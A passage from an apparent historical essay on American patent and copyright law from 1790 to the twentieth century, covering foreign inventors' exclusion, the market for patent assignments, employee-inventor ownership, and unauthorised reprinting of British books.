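John Craig, one of Thornton's successors, refused to read applications. A Senate committee under John Ruggles then complained of the "unrestrained and promiscuous grant" of patents, and in 1836 Congress created full-time examiners. By Khan's count, patents fell from 752 in 1835 to 426 in 1837. The drop suggests that many of the earlier patents would have failed an examination, though the financial panic of 1837 may account for part of it.

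Some people did patent foreign machines. History News Network credits Ben-Atar with showing that Americans were in practice "receiving patents for technology pirated from abroad". One of his examples is the patent of George Parkinson, whose partner Tench Coxe privately described the pair as "not the inventors, but the introducers". Parkinson and Pollard both got their patents in 1791, when the board was still examining applications. Their cases show that the board would sometimes reward an importer, but not how many importers got patents once examination stopped.

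The most striking evidence for the later period comes from Thornton, who told John Quincy Adams in 1804 that "almost all the applications for Patents" were not new. This was one exasperated official's opinion, and it does not separate foreign inventions from American ones. A proper count would be difficult now because a fire destroyed the Patent Office's records in December 1836.

Some importers could have taken the oath in good faith. An importer had to swear that he believed himself the "true inventor or discoverer", and he may have known that the English meaning of these words included importers. He could rely on that meaning at least until the courts ruled otherwise.

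A patent on an imported machine was also weak. Under the 1793 act, a court would declare it void if a defendant proved that the machine had already been in use or had been described in an earlier publication. The foreign inventor usually had no American right to lose, so such patents mainly hurt other Americans, who might pay for a licence to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

### What exclusion meant for a foreign inventor

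If Horrocks had sued the Waltham company in Massachusetts, he would have lost, because the 1793 act allowed only someone with an American patent to sue. Even if a clerk had issued him one by mistake, the company could have pleaded that, as an alien, he had no right to it. A federal court listed this defence in *Whittemore v. Cutter*.

How much these laws hurt foreign inventors depends partly on how many wanted American patents, and the evidence on that is poor. Khan reports that "significant numbers" petitioned Congress and won the right to patent, but gives no total. Khan describes foreign patenting after 1836 as slight until the middle of the twentieth century and attributes this largely to the superiority of American technology. That explanation seems doubtful for the years before 1861, when a British applicant had to pay $500.

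Khan gives a figure for one country, Switzerland, whose residents obtained 585 American patents between 1836 and 1888, about 330 of them in the last ten years. That leaves roughly 255 for the first four decades, or about six a year. Switzerland was a small country with no patent law of its own, so these numbers are a poor guide to what British inventors did. A sharp rise in American patents granted to British inventors just after 1861 would suggest that the fees had been keeping them out.

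### What citizens got for thirty dollars

The same laws were generous to Americans. An English applicant had to take his papers through seven offices, get the sovereign's signature twice, and pay more than sixteen times the American fee. An American could mail his application without paying postage. In 1830 the United States issued 544 patents and Britain 180, although the American total included many that an examiner would have refused. American patentees paid no renewal fees, and they could sell their rights, as many did.

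Patentees also had strong remedies. The 1793 act made an infringer pay at least three times the usual price of a licence. It also let patentees sue in the federal circuit courts, and in 1819 Congress gave those courts jurisdiction over all cases arising under the patent laws, according to the Federal Judicial Center. To find an invention useful, judges required only that it not be frivolous or mischievous. The Waltham company, which had freely used Horrocks's design, benefited from these courts when it enforced its own patents. In *Boston Manufacturing Company v. Fiske*, the court held that a jury could add a patentee's legal fees to the damages.

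Khan and Sokoloff (2001), in *The Early Development of Intellectual Property Institutions in the United States*, describe the American system as broadly accessible and strictly enforced. This description fits the period after 1836 better than the earlier one. Swanson cites only six reported patent decisions for 1800 to 1809, and fewer than forty in each of the next three decades. Lawsuits were expensive, and Thornton feared that false patents would "ruin" true inventors by forcing them to sue. Before Congress brought back examination in 1836, a citizen's patent was cheap and came with strong remedies, but neither he nor a buyer could be confident that it was valid.

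### Joining the Paris Convention

By the 1870s American inventors wanted protection in other countries. American officials suggested the first international patent conference, held in Vienna in 1873, because they worried that American exhibits at that year's exposition would be copied. The meeting was also a chance to protest against an Austrian law under which patentees could lose their patents if they did not work their inventions within a year. Congress had imposed a rather similar requirement on foreign patentees in 1836.

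In the negotiations that followed, the United States wanted reciprocity instead of national treatment, which would have required other countries to treat American patentees as well as American law did. Khan argues that the country's liberal patent laws weakened its bargaining position. Governments with harsher laws could offer to relax them, but the United States had little left to concede.

The United States nevertheless joined the Paris Convention in 1887. Giving foreigners the same patent rights as citizens was by then a much smaller concession than it would have been in 1793. Congress had removed most of the discrimination against foreigners in 1861, and American firms that owed their success to patents were expanding abroad. The United States issued 20,403 patents in 1887, more than twice as many as Britain.

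## How American patents were sold and assigned to employers

American law granted patents only to individuals, so companies such as the Boston Manufacturing Company, which enforced patents in court, had to acquire them from inventors. They usually did so by assignment, a written transfer of ownership. Congress provided for assignments in the 1790 act, and they became very common. In January 1911 alone, American sellers filed 1,869 assignment contracts with the Patent Office.

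### What a buyer got

An inventor could sell a whole patent, a share in it, or the exclusive rights for part of the country. William Woodworth, who invented a planing machine, assigned James Strong half of his rights for "ten dollars, and other valuable considerations", according to a deed quoted in a U.S. Supreme Court case. A buyer's territory could be a single county. An 1843 deed, quoted in a decision on FindLaw, covered the right to build and use patented machines, and to license others to do so, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

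A licence gave permission to use an invention but left the patentee owning the patent, which affected who could sue. The Supreme Court case *Gayler v. Wilder* (1850) concerned the Salamander, a fireproof safe invented by Daniel Fitzgerald of New York. A later owner of the patent had given another man the right to make and sell the safes in New York but kept some right to do so himself. Because the other man did not have the territory to himself, the justices treated the arrangement as a licence and held that the owner was the right person to sue infringers. They also upheld Fitzgerald's sale of his invention before the patent was issued, so inventors could look for buyers while their applications were pending.

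To make an assignment legally binding, the parties had to file a complete copy with the Patent Office within three months. Clerks entered each contract in a register and summarised it in a digest arranged by the first letter of the patentee's surname. The parties to a licence did not have to file it, so historians can count patent sales much better than licences.

### The trade in patents

Naomi Lamoreaux and Kenneth Sokoloff's *Inventive Activity and the Market for Technology in the United States, 1840-1920* (1999) uses records of patent assignments from 1837 onwards, since the Patent Office fire had destroyed the earlier ones. They estimate that in the 1840s inventors and their buyers filed three to six assignments for every patent issued, and that 80 to 90 percent of these covered only a territory. High transport costs meant that a manufacturer in Ohio did not compete with one in Massachusetts,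 so an inventor could sell the same patent to both. Once railways let one factory supply the whole country, manufacturers wanted national rights. Territorial sales fell to 23 percent of contracts in January 1871 and about 1 percent in January 1911.

The two also drew random samples from the Patent Office's annual reports to see how often inventors sold early, and to whom. The reports named anyone who had acquired rights by the date of issue. *The Reorganization of Inventive Activity in the United States* (Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal, 2011) extended the samples to the late 1920s.

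| Years | Patents in sample | Assigned by date of issue | Assigned to a company by date of issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–71 | 1,425 | 16.1% | 2.7% |
| 1890–91 | 2,022 | 29.2% | 13.5% |
| 1910–11 | 2,498 | 30.8% | 19.8% |
| 1928–29 | 2,297 | 56.1% | 48.9% |

The buyers changed more than the table suggests. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2002) used a slightly different selection of patents in *Intermediaries in the U.S. Market for Technology, 1870-1920* and found that 52 percent of the assignments in 1870–71 went to groups that included the inventor or a relative. Many of the other members were probably local partners who had put up money. By 1910–11 the share going to such groups had fallen to 25 percent, while the share going to companies had risen from 24 to 64 percent.

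The table leaves out patents that inventors sold after issue. These later sales made up 72 percent of the contracts filed in January 1871 but 37 percent in January 1911, so the trade around 1870 was larger than the first row shows. Sales shifted earlier partly because patent examination slowed. The median wait for a patent rose from four months in 1874 to twelve in 1911, which gave inventors longer to find a buyer before issue.

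Large companies shared the trade in patents with smaller ones. In 1928–29, firms with at least $10 million in assets had been assigned 20.5 percent of all patents by the date of issue, and companies not listed in Moody's investment manual, most of them presumably smaller, had been assigned 22.1 percent. The large firms were strongest in the Middle Atlantic states, while around the Great Lakes more patents went to the smaller companies, where the inventor was often an officer or owner.

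### Patent agents

Selling a patent took time, and buyers had trouble judging what an invention was worth. By the early 1880s about 550 agents and lawyers were registered to practise before the Patent Office, and some of them also brought inventors and buyers together. To measure the agents' role, Lamoreaux and Sokoloff looked at contracts from the first three months of 1871, 1891 and 1911 for patentees whose surnames began with B. Digests of these contracts usually named a contact person. Registered agents were the contact for 30 percent of the contracts in 1871 and 58 percent in 1911, while the share with a buyer or seller as the contact fell from 34 to under 10 percent.

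Inventors who used agents also seem to have sold faster. In 1871, 61 percent of the contracts that agents handled came before the patent was issued, compared with 8 percent of those the parties handled themselves. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff take this as a sign that agents were good at finding buyers. But an agent already working on an inventor's application would naturally handle the paperwork if the inventor found a buyer in the meantime, so the gap probably overstates what agents contributed.

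Some agents did more than paperwork. Edward Van Winkle was an engineer with an office in New York's Flatiron Building. His 1905 diary records lunches with investors, tips about who was looking for an elevator safety device, and shares he took in new companies. In May a businessman named Richardson offered $3,000 to $4,000 for two patents belonging to an inventor, Edward Howe. He promised Van Winkle a 10 percent commission, and more if Van Winkle could get the patents for less. Van Winkle wrote that he "had a hard fight to get Howe to accept terms". This arrangement gave Van Winkle a conflict of interest, though Howe apparently knew of the commission and continued to do business with him.

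Inventors' manuals warned against a worse kind of agent, who charged $25 to $250 in advance and seldom sold anything. But an agent or lawyer who believed in an invention might help an inventor who could not afford a patent. Lansing Onderdonk, who invented a lock-stitch sewing machine, patented it only after a lawyer agreed to let him pay when he could.

### Who the patentees were

In the early republic most patentees were occasional inventors. According to Khan and Sokoloff's figures, 57 percent of the patents issued between 1830 and 1842 went to people who obtained only one in their careers, and about 4 percent went to people who obtained ten or more. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff found that in 1870–71 the first group's share was 21 percent and the second's was 29 percent. The two counts come from different data sets, so the comparison is rough, but the change is too large to be explained by method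 alone. Even so, a third of patents in 1910–11 still went to people with only one.

Khan and Sokoloff studied "great inventors" active before the Civil War and found that about two-thirds of them earned some income by selling or licensing patents. This fits Khan's view that the American patent system was open to people without the capital to start a factory. They could obtain a patent cheaply and leave production to someone else.

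Lamoreaux and Sokoloff argue that the market for patents made full-time invention possible. Patents per million residents rose from about 28 a year in the 1840s to 325 in 1870–71, while the trade in patents also grew. The regions with the most trade per patent generally had the most patents per person. They concede that it is difficult to prove which caused which, and the same problem affects their evidence on individuals. Patentees in the 1910–11 sample who had assigned their patents to companies averaged 33 patents over their careers, against 6 for those who had not. Perhaps these inventors produced more because they could sell their patents, but companies may also have sought out or employed people who were already prolific.

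### Who owned what an employee invented

An assignment to a company could be a sale by an independent inventor or a transfer by an employee, and the Patent Office did not record which. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff think employees accounted for only a modest share of these assignments through the 1920s. In *Working Knowledge* (2009), the legal historian Catherine Fisk focuses on how employers came to own what their employees invented.

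According to Oliver Lee Bateman's 2011 review of *Working Knowledge*, courts before the Civil War resolved most patent disputes between employers and employees in the employee's favour. But an employer could still gain the right to use an employee's invention. James Harley, who worked for wages at a Pittsburgh foundry, found a better way of casting iron rollers. He experimented at the firm's expense, the firm raised his wages, and he let it use the method without asking for payment. He later patented the method and assigned the patent to another partnership, which sued his old employers. In *McClurg v. Kingsland* (1843), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these facts justified presuming that Harley had given his employers a licence.

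Lawyers came to call this kind of licence a shop right. *Lipscomb's Walker on Patents* explains that an employee who perfects an invention in working hours with the employer's materials must let the employer use it, but the right is "non-exclusive". The employee still owns the patent and can sell it to the employer's competitors. Harley's old employers could go on casting rollers without paying, but they could not stop anyone else from doing so.

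From the 1870s, employers began to win more than this. Fisk (2007) argues in *An Ingenious Man Enabled by Contract* that judges moved control of workplace knowledge from skilled employees to firms through the fiction of an implied contract, which read unwritten terms into the employment relationship. In one case from the 1890s, a court held that dye recipes were trade secrets of a Philadelphia textile mill and not part of the dyers' own skill. In another, a court enforced a written contract that assigned an employee's future patents to the Duke tobacco companies of North Carolina. Until then, Fisk says, skilled workers had expected to use what they knew to start their own businesses.

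The Supreme Court went further in *Standard Parts v. Peck* (1924). A company had hired William Peck at $300 a month to develop a process and machinery for making the front springs of Ford cars. Peck succeeded, patented the result, and argued that the company had only a shop right. The justices held that the company owned the invention because it had paid him to invent it.

*United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corporation* (1933) limited this rule. Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell, two employees in the radio section of the federal Bureau of Standards, had devised ways to run radio equipment from ordinary household current. They did part of the work in the government's laboratory, but nobody had assigned them the problem. The government claimed the patents, but the Supreme Court gave it only a shop right. The Court held that general employment in research, even in the same field, was not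 enough to transfer ownership.

As late as 1933, many employees without a written agreement owned their inventions. This suggests that written contracts did more than implied ones to transfer patents to firms, at least by the end of the period Fisk studied. A contract assigning future inventions could cover work that the employee had not been hired to do, and it spared the employer a dispute over whose time and materials had gone into an invention. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (1997), in *Inventors, Firms, and the Market for Technology*, found that employees at first resisted signing such contracts and changed jobs too often for firms to enforce them effectively. Firms had more success in the early twentieth century, as invention became more expensive and riskier to pursue alone, and by the 1920s the contracts were increasingly common.

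### Reward for inventors or control by firms

Lamoreaux and Sokoloff give a fairly hopeful account of inventors who sold their patents and spent the time they saved on inventing, while Fisk describes what employees lost. Both can be right because they are largely about different people. Van Winkle's clients could negotiate a price for a finished invention, whereas an employee who had signed away future patents had to negotiate his wages before anyone knew what he would invent. In return, he got a steady income, and his employer paid for the failures.

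Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Decline of the Independent Inventor*, found that successive generations of highly productive inventors were increasingly likely to form long-term attachments to firms. These inventors tended to be employees in the Northeast and were more often owners or officers in the Midwest, so Fisk's account probably fits the Northeast better. It is harder to tell whether inventors as a group ended up richer or poorer, since the counts of assignments do not include prices or wages.

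Some modern evidence suggests that ownership rules affect what employees can do. Armstrong, Glaeser, Park and Timmermans (2025) studied an American appeals court ruling that shifted patent rights from inventors to their employers. After the ruling, the affected inventors were less likely to keep patent rights, assign patents to a new employer, or leave their jobs. Fisk describes a similar loss of independence a century earlier, although inventors then worked under very different conditions.

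### What the trade in patents means for the claim about copying

Thousands of firms and individuals paid for patents that they could have infringed, and by the late 1920s companies were acquiring about half of all new patents before they were issued. American industry therefore did not grow by ignoring intellectual property in general.

But this market is not evidence that Americans paid for foreign technology, because the patents traded were American. Most foreign inventors could not get American patents before 1836, and until 1861 they had to pay far more for them than Americans did. The market also grew mainly after 1840, long after Slater and Lowell, so it is little help in explaining how the cotton industry began.

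The two practices could support each other. Paul Moody improved Horrocks's dressing machine at Waltham without owing Horrocks anything, and American law allowed a citizen in his position to patent a genuine improvement and sell the patent. Americans could therefore get the foreign part of a technology for free and charge one another for what they added. How often they did so is unknown, because assignment contracts identified the patent and the parties but not the earlier machines the inventor had built on.

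## British books reprinted without permission, 1790 to 1891

Congress opened the patent system to foreigners in 1836, though at a high price, but until 1891 it denied American copyright to authors who lived abroad. American publishers reprinted British books on a large scale. In 1820 the publisher Samuel Goodrich estimated that about 70 percent of American book manufacture was based on works by British authors (Wilf 2011, *Copyright and Social Movements in Late Nineteenth-Century America*).

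Reprinting was lawful, so the arguments were mostly about who gained and who lost. British authors said that Americans were robbing them, and some American authors complained that they could not compete with books that publishers could print without paying the author. Defenders of reprinting said that it let more readers afford books.

### The exemption of 1790

Congress wrote in section 5 of the Copyright Act of 1790 that nothing in the act would prohibit the "importation or vending, reprinting or publishing" of works by noncitizens abroad. It kept this exclusion when it revised the law in 1831 and 1870. Spoo (2017) notes in *Courtesy Paratexts*, a study of how American publishers handled foreign books, that a few foreign authors found ways around it. Harriet Beecher Stowe, for example, had the idea of going into partnership with the English novelist Elizabeth Gaskell.

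People disagree about whether Congress denied foreign authors copyright in 1790 as a deliberate policy. Peter Baldwin, a historian who compared European and American copyright in *The Copyright Wars* (2014), thinks it did, and wrote in Newsweek that the founders wanted European culture "freely on tap" for a young nation and "proudly hailed their pilfering". Copyhype (2014), a blog on copyright law, replied that most countries' laws excluded foreigners at the time and that no record survives of any debate on the act's provisions. The bill largely followed the British copyright statute of 1710 and earlier state laws. Representative Aedanus Burke of South Carolina had asked for it four months before President Washington signed it, because "several gentlemen" had recently published works that other people might secretly print.

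Section 5 was probably deliberate, though Copyhype is right that there is little evidence of motive. The British statute had a similar clause, which allowed people to import and sell books in Greek, Latin and other foreign languages. Whoever adapted it for Congress extended it to any work by a noncitizen abroad and also allowed reprinting. Spoo also describes the exclusion as deliberate. This does not show that the founders were proud of it or meant it to educate the public. Baldwin's description fits the 1830s better, when a senator defended cheap foreign books as a way to educate the public.

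### What a reprint cost

An American publisher had to acquire the copyright to a new American book from its author, but for a British book it paid only for paper, printing and binding. In 1838 the Philadelphia firm Carey and Hart made 1,000 copies of William Makepeace Thackeray's *The Yellowplush Correspondence* for 24 cents each, according to The Victorian Web, and paid Thackeray nothing. Reprinters could also reduce their risk by waiting to see which books sold well in London.

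A tariff on imported books also helped reprinters, because it raised the price of the London edition, while a reprinter needed to import only one copy. Publishers asked Congress for such a tariff in the 1840s for this reason, according to American Heritage's *Copy Wrong* (2025).

Without copyright, any publisher could reprint a British book for free, so it was hard to make money on one. The first to market had a great advantage. Publishers bribed English pressmen for early sheets, shipped them over and had cheap editions out within hours of their arrival. The first publisher might still be only days or hours ahead of its competitors, who also benefited from its advertising. In the 1840s weekly papers printed whole English novels on enormous sheets and mailed them at newspaper rates. Harper and Brothers of New York, which considered itself Dickens's authorised publisher, responded by selling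 his novels in unbound parts for 12.5 cents and even 6 cents.

### The courtesy of the trade

By about 1850 the larger publishers had worked out a substitute for copyright, which they called the courtesy of the trade. Each firm left alone the foreign books that another had claimed.

A publisher claimed a book by announcing that it would reprint it. At first the earliest announcement took priority, but publishers disputed who had announced first. Publishers then gave priority to a firm that had bought advance sheets (proofs of the British edition) or reached an agreement with the author. A firm that had published and paid an author could also expect first refusal of his next book. Ticknor of Boston established its claim to Alfred Tennyson in 1842, for example, and other houses respected it when his later works appeared.

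Firms could sell their claims to one another, often by handing over sheets or printing plates. No firm could claim a long-dead or classic author, or a book that several firms had already reprinted. At least ten major houses, including Harper, Scribner, Appleton, Putnam and Henry Holt, followed these rules in the 1870s.

A publisher that found another firm ignoring its claim usually began with a polite letter. When Harper planned to print *The Return of the Native*, Holt pointed out that he was Thomas Hardy's authorised American publisher, and Harper withdrew. If letters failed, the publisher might complain in the trade press, as Harper and Scribner both did in 1881 after each issued its own edition of Thomas Carlyle's *Reminiscences*.

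Stronger penalties cost both sides money. When T. L. McElrath printed Dickens's *Hard Times* in 1854, Harper brought out an edition at half the price and reportedly drove him out of business. The harshest penalty was to reprint the offender's foreign authors. Harper did this in 1870 to Fields, Osgood and Company, the successor to Ticknor, by issuing an illustrated Tennyson. Other publishers then issued their own editions, which damaged the firm's relationship of almost thirty years with Tennyson.

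Publishers had to rely on these penalties because the courts would not enforce courtesy. In *Sheldon v. Houghton* (1865), the plaintiffs argued in a federal court in New York that the goodwill created by courtesy was often very valuable and that publishers bought and sold it. The court answered that a claim resting on "the mere will" of the trade could "hardly be called property at all". Courtesy therefore worked best among firms that had foreign authors to lose.

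### What British authors received

Some British authors earned good money from trade courtesy. The table gives examples of payments Spoo reports, some of which went to the author's British publisher.

| Author and work | American publisher | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Scott, each Waverley novel | Carey | £75 |
| Walter Scott, *Life of Napoleon* (1827) | Carey | £300 |
| Charles Dickens, *The Pickwick Papers* | Carey | £50, as a gift in 1838 |
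| Thomas Macaulay, *History of England* (1849) | Harper | £200 |
| Charles Dickens, *Little Dorrit* | Harper | £250, for magazine rights |
| Charles Dickens, *Great Expectations* | Harper | £1,250, for magazine rights |
| Charles Dickens, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* | Harper | £2,000, for magazine rights |
| Thomas Hardy, many editions in the 1870s and 1880s | Holt | 10 percent royalty |
| Rhoda Broughton, each novel | Appleton | $1,000 |

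Dickens was far from typical. The New York publisher George Haven Putnam estimated in 1876 that payments for advance sheets averaged between £25 and £100.

Economists have used these payments to argue that authors can earn a good living without copyright. Barnold Law's *Copyright* (2015), which reprints an early abstract by the economist Stan Liebowitz, traces the argument largely to a 1934 article by Arnold Plant. Plant relied on an 1878 report by a British royal commission. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, claimed in 1970 that many English writers had earned more from American advance sheets than from royalties on their English sales.

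Liebowitz (2016), in *Paradise Lost or Fantasy Island*, reexamined this evidence and added records of payments by leading American publishers. He found that British authors got little or nothing until those publishers agreed not to compete for their books. Even then, many authors received no payment, and the rest received considerably less than they would have earned under copyright. Nobody can observe what they would have earned, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The timing makes sense, because before courtesy took hold, advance sheets gave a publisher only a short head start, and few books can have been worth much on those terms.

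British authors lost money from these reprints, though some lost much more than others. Spoo thinks the losses did not seriously weaken their reasons to write, since British copyright still protected their sales at home. Thackeray got nothing for his first American book but later earned money from the American market, though he never had copyright there.

### Dickens changes publishers, and the cheap libraries

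Trade courtesy was weakest for the most profitable books. By 1864 at least twelve American firms were printing Dickens regardless of anyone's claim. Harper had paid him for magazine rights, while T. B. Peterson of Philadelphia claimed the right to publish his novels as books because it had contributed to Harper's payments. In 1867 Ticknor and Fields offered Dickens a £200 advance and a 10 percent royalty on his collected works. He accepted, and announced that his life's work was "utterly worthless and profitless" to him in America unless it carried the Ticknor and Fields imprint.

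A trade journal called Dickens "ungenerous" and accused him of violating trade custom. It is hard to see what promise he had broken, since the publishers had divided up his works largely among themselves. Peterson advertised a "great reduction" in its prices, and cloth volumes that had cost $4 two years earlier now sold for $3. Harper and Ticknor later agreed to share his future titles and left Peterson out.

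New firms did more lasting damage in the 1870s and 1880s. They sold foreign novels in paper editions, sometimes for as little as ten or twenty cents, in series such as George Munro's Seaside Library. The old penalties hardly affected these firms because they did not care what the established houses thought of them, already sold at very low prices, and had few relationships with foreign authors to spoil. Their competition made Hardy's books unprofitable for Holt, who had been paying him royalties, and made it hard for Appleton to keep paying authors like Broughton.

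Munro portrayed himself as a reformer. He said that the courtesy publishers had "dictated terms, and precious low ones too" to foreign authors by agreeing not to interfere with one another. Firms that refused to bid for each other's authors probably did hold down what those authors earned. Such an agreement might well have been illegal after the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, though nobody ever challenged it in court. It is less clear that courtesy raised prices for readers, since publishers had to keep prices low enough to discourage outsiders. But Harper admitted in 1877 that "the people are benefited" when publishers fought over a book.

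### Clay's bill and Dickens's first visit

The campaign for a legal remedy began long before the cheap libraries. In February 1837 Senator Henry Clay of Kentucky presented a petition from British authors who wanted American copyright. He proposed a bill to grant copyright to British and French authors if an American edition was manufactured within a month of publication abroad. Clay was a leading advocate of protecting American industry, and the condition would have kept the printing in American shops.

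The Senate debate contained most of the arguments that people would use for the next fifty years. James Buchanan of Pennsylvania, a future president, said that cheap editions put foreign works "within the reach of every individual". He also suggested that copyright might lose British authors more in fame than it gained them in money. William Preston of South Carolina answered that American authors were suffering because publishers could sell British books without paying for copyright. Thirty Americans, including the telegraph inventor Samuel Morse, sent their own petition that month, calling native writers "as indispensable as a native militia". Another 130 people signed a petition from Boston in 1838, but Congress did nothing.

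Dickens took up the cause when he visited the United States in 1842. At a banquet in Boston he said he hoped authors in each country would soon receive "some substantial profit and return" from the other. The guests applauded wildly, but newspapers the next day accused him of bad taste. When he raised the subject again in Hartford, the Hartford Times told him, "we want no advice on the subject". Some newspapers had a financial interest in the question. The New York Herald attacked *American Notes*, his book about the trip, as coarse and vulgar, and sold 50,000 copies of its own unauthorised edition in two days.

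Dickens called himself "the greatest loser" alive under the existing law, and he may have been right. But he exaggerated when he wrote home that May about American booksellers who grew rich on books whose authors "do not reap one farthing". The Philadelphia firm of Lea and Blanchard paid him a total of £280 for *The Old Curiosity Shop*, *Barnaby Rudge* and the last part of *Oliver Twist*, though this was a small sum compared with his American sales.

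### Publishers, printers and American authors

American publishers told Congress that if English authors controlled their own works, American editors could not "alter and adapt them to American taste". A stronger argument was that publishers who had to pay British authors would presumably charge more and sell fewer copies. John Palfrey, editor of the North American Review, replied in an 1842 editorial, quoted by Wondermark, that a publisher would pay no more for a copyright than he could afford, and that an English author would want a price low enough for wide circulation. Palfrey was partly right, but a seller with no competitors can often earn more by selling fewer copies at a higher price, and competition among reprinters kept publishers from doing this.

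The printing trades worried about jobs. If British authors could obtain American copyright without conditions, their publishers could print the books in Britain and ship them to the United States, and no American firm could lawfully print a competing edition. Henry Carey, an economist who favoured tariffs, opposed international copyright because he wanted to protect American industry and keep books cheap. Some publishers came to support international copyright on the condition that the books be manufactured in the United States. Harper took this position in 1884, saying that books might become hard to obtain if the supply came from London.

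In *Authors, Publishers and Politicians*, Barnes attributes the repeated failure of Anglo-American copyright agreements mainly to lobbying. In the 1850s, the American secretary of state and the British minister signed a copyright treaty, but it failed in the Senate. The lobbyists clearly had influence, but Barnes goes too far in saying that Congress did not decide the question on its merits. Cheap books and printers' jobs did benefit Americans, even though the people who made this argument profited from them.

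Supporters of copyright said that reprinting hurt American authors as well as British ones. American Heritage reports that Emerson, Longfellow and Hawthorne had to pay publishers to print their books, since few publishers wanted to pay an American when they could reprint a famous British author for free. In the usual comparison, repeated by HuffPost, a book by an American might cost $1 and one by a foreigner as little as ten cents. If those prices were typical, the lack of foreign copyright put American authors at a large price disadvantage.

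### The 1891 act and later treaties

In 1884 supporters of reform founded the American Copyright League, which campaigned for foreign authors' rights as a matter of public morality and good government. Henry Charles Lea, Carey's nephew and a supporter of international copyright, drafted the bill that finally passed. The International Copyright Act of March 1891, known as the Chace Act, was a compromise with the printing trades. A foreign author could obtain American copyright if his country offered Americans similar rights, but the book had to be printed from type set in the United States or from plates made from that type. In practice, an American edition also had to appear no later than the foreign one.

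American authors also had to meet the typesetting requirement, but foreigners found it much harder. A British novelist needed an American publisher before anyone knew whether the book would succeed in London. Many foreign authors failed to qualify for copyright, so American publishers could still reprint their books freely. Some publishers continued to observe trade courtesy toward these authors. As late as 1965, Ballantine Books printed a statement by J. R. R. Tolkien in its edition of *The Lord of the Rings*, which lacked secure American copyright.

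In a government report of 1901, publishers disagreed about how the 1891 copyright act had affected prices. Several said it had made little or no difference, while others said readers were paying more. Their answers are hard to interpret because the questions compared copyright with "piracy" without separating courtesy editions from those whose publishers paid the author nothing.

Congress gave up the manufacturing requirement slowly. In 1909 it exempted foreign-language books of foreign origin but required most other books to be printed and bound in the United States as well as typeset there. From September 1955 the Universal Copyright Convention exempted qualifying foreign works that carried a proper copyright notice. Congress planned to end the requirement in 1982 but postponed this until July 1986. In 1989 the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright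 treaty, and notices became optional.

### Khan's "Does Copyright Piracy Pay?"

Khan (2004), in *Does Copyright Piracy Pay*, made the most careful attempt to measure how reprinting affected the United States. She used copyright registrations, lawsuits and three data sets: 2,658 book prices from 1832 to 1858, about 1,500 observations of profit margins from a major publisher's accounts for the same years, and a set covering 1,367 literary authors between 1790 and 1920.

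Khan found no support in the price data for the claim that cheaper foreign books were hurting American ones. In the records of Ticknor and Fields, reprints of European authors sold for more than copyrighted books by Americans, contrary to the popular story about ten-cent foreign novels. Readers may have preferred European authors and been willing to pay more for them, in which case foreign copyright would not have made American authors any more popular.

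Khan's comparison shows only a correlation, as Li, MacGarvie and Moser point out in *Dead Poets' Property*, so it does not rule out an effect of copyright on prices. They studied that effect in Britain, where an 1814 law lengthened copyright for books by dead authors but made little difference to books by living ones. Among books in print for fourteen years or less, the average price for dead authors then rose from about 18 to 33 shillings, while for living authors it stayed near 17. They had only 42 editions by dead authors, but the result suggests that British books would have cost Americans more under copyright.

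Ticknor and Fields was also an unusual source for a study of free reprinting. It was a leading courtesy house that paid Tennyson and Robert Browning, so many of its foreign books had a kind of private protection. Its prices are a poor guide to those of the weekly papers that sold novels for a few cents, and the data end well before the cheap libraries appeared. Americans may have faced much tougher competition at the bottom of the market than Khan's price comparison indicates.

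Khan found that two-thirds of bestselling fiction authors between 1790 and 1829 were foreign. American writers became more successful after the 1830s and were in the majority by the early twentieth century. Much of this improvement came while publishers could still reprint foreign books without permission. Khan found no sign that the lack of international copyright discouraged people from becoming writers, although the effect of the 1891 reform on professional authorship varied with the type of book. However, a study of people who became authors cannot easily count those who gave up. Growth in population, schooling and income could also have made American writers more successful even if foreign competition was holding them back.

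Publishers, too, seem to have managed without legal protection for foreign books. Khan's regressions showed no harm to profits, and Khan (2002), in *Intellectual Property and Economic Development*, explains that firms could still make money by getting to market first, building a reputation, and selling the same work at different qualities and prices. Peterson's 1867 editions of Dickens, for example, ran from 75 cents on buff paper to $3 in cloth. Publishers also created private rights through courtesy, though these were more expensive to maintain than legal rights. But the accounts of a successful firm may overstate how well publishers did, because they leave out those that failed, such as McElrath.

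Khan concludes that the United States benefited from reprinting. She also argues that copyright law followed economic development, and that Congress protected foreigners only once protection suited the country. According to a later summary of her views from Bowdoin College, where she teaches, the balance shifted as Americans began to produce "cultural goods worth protecting". This is plausible, but if Congress changed the law because American literature was already growing stronger, the later success of American authors is poor evidence of the 1891 act's effects.

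Khan's conclusion seems best supported for readers, who got foreign books without paying for copyright, and less well supported for American authors, since nobody can observe how they would have done if Clay's bill had passed. It also covers only the United States. Part of what Americans gained was money that British authors would otherwise have received, and she considers the effect on the world as a whole uncertain.

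## How long American copyright has lasted

Foreign authors who qualified under the 1891 act got the same copyright as Americans, which lasted 28 years and could be renewed for 14 more. On those terms, a British novel published that year would have been free for anyone to reprint by 1933. Congress has since raised the maximum to 95 years for books published before 1978, and most later books stay under copyright until 70 years after the author's death. But for most of this history, owners had to renew their copyrights to get the maximum, and most never did.

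### From fourteen years to ninety-five

The table lists the main changes and the year a book published in 1930 would have entered the public domain under each set of rules.

| Act | Term for a published book | What the owner had to do | 1930 book, not renewed | 1930 book, renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 years, plus 14 if the author was alive | Record the title before publication, and again to renew | 1944 | 1958 |
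| 1831 | 28 years, plus 14 | The same, and print a notice in every copy | 1958 | 1972 |
| 1909 | 28 years, plus 28 | Publish with a notice; renew in the 28th year | 1958 | 1986 |
| 1976 | Existing copyrights: 28 years, plus 47. New works: author's life plus 50 | Print a notice (until 1989); renew older copyrights (until 1992) | 1958 | 2006 |
| 1998 | Copyrights from before 1978: 28 years, plus 67. Later works: author's life plus 70 | Nothing | 1958 | 2026 |

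The U.S. Copyright Office's text of the *Copyright Act of 1790* required an author to record the title with the clerk of the local federal court for sixty cents, advertise the record in a newspaper for four weeks, and send a copy of the book to the secretary of state. Only a living author could get the second term, and he had to record and advertise the title again. In 1831 Congress let an author's widow or children renew if he had died.

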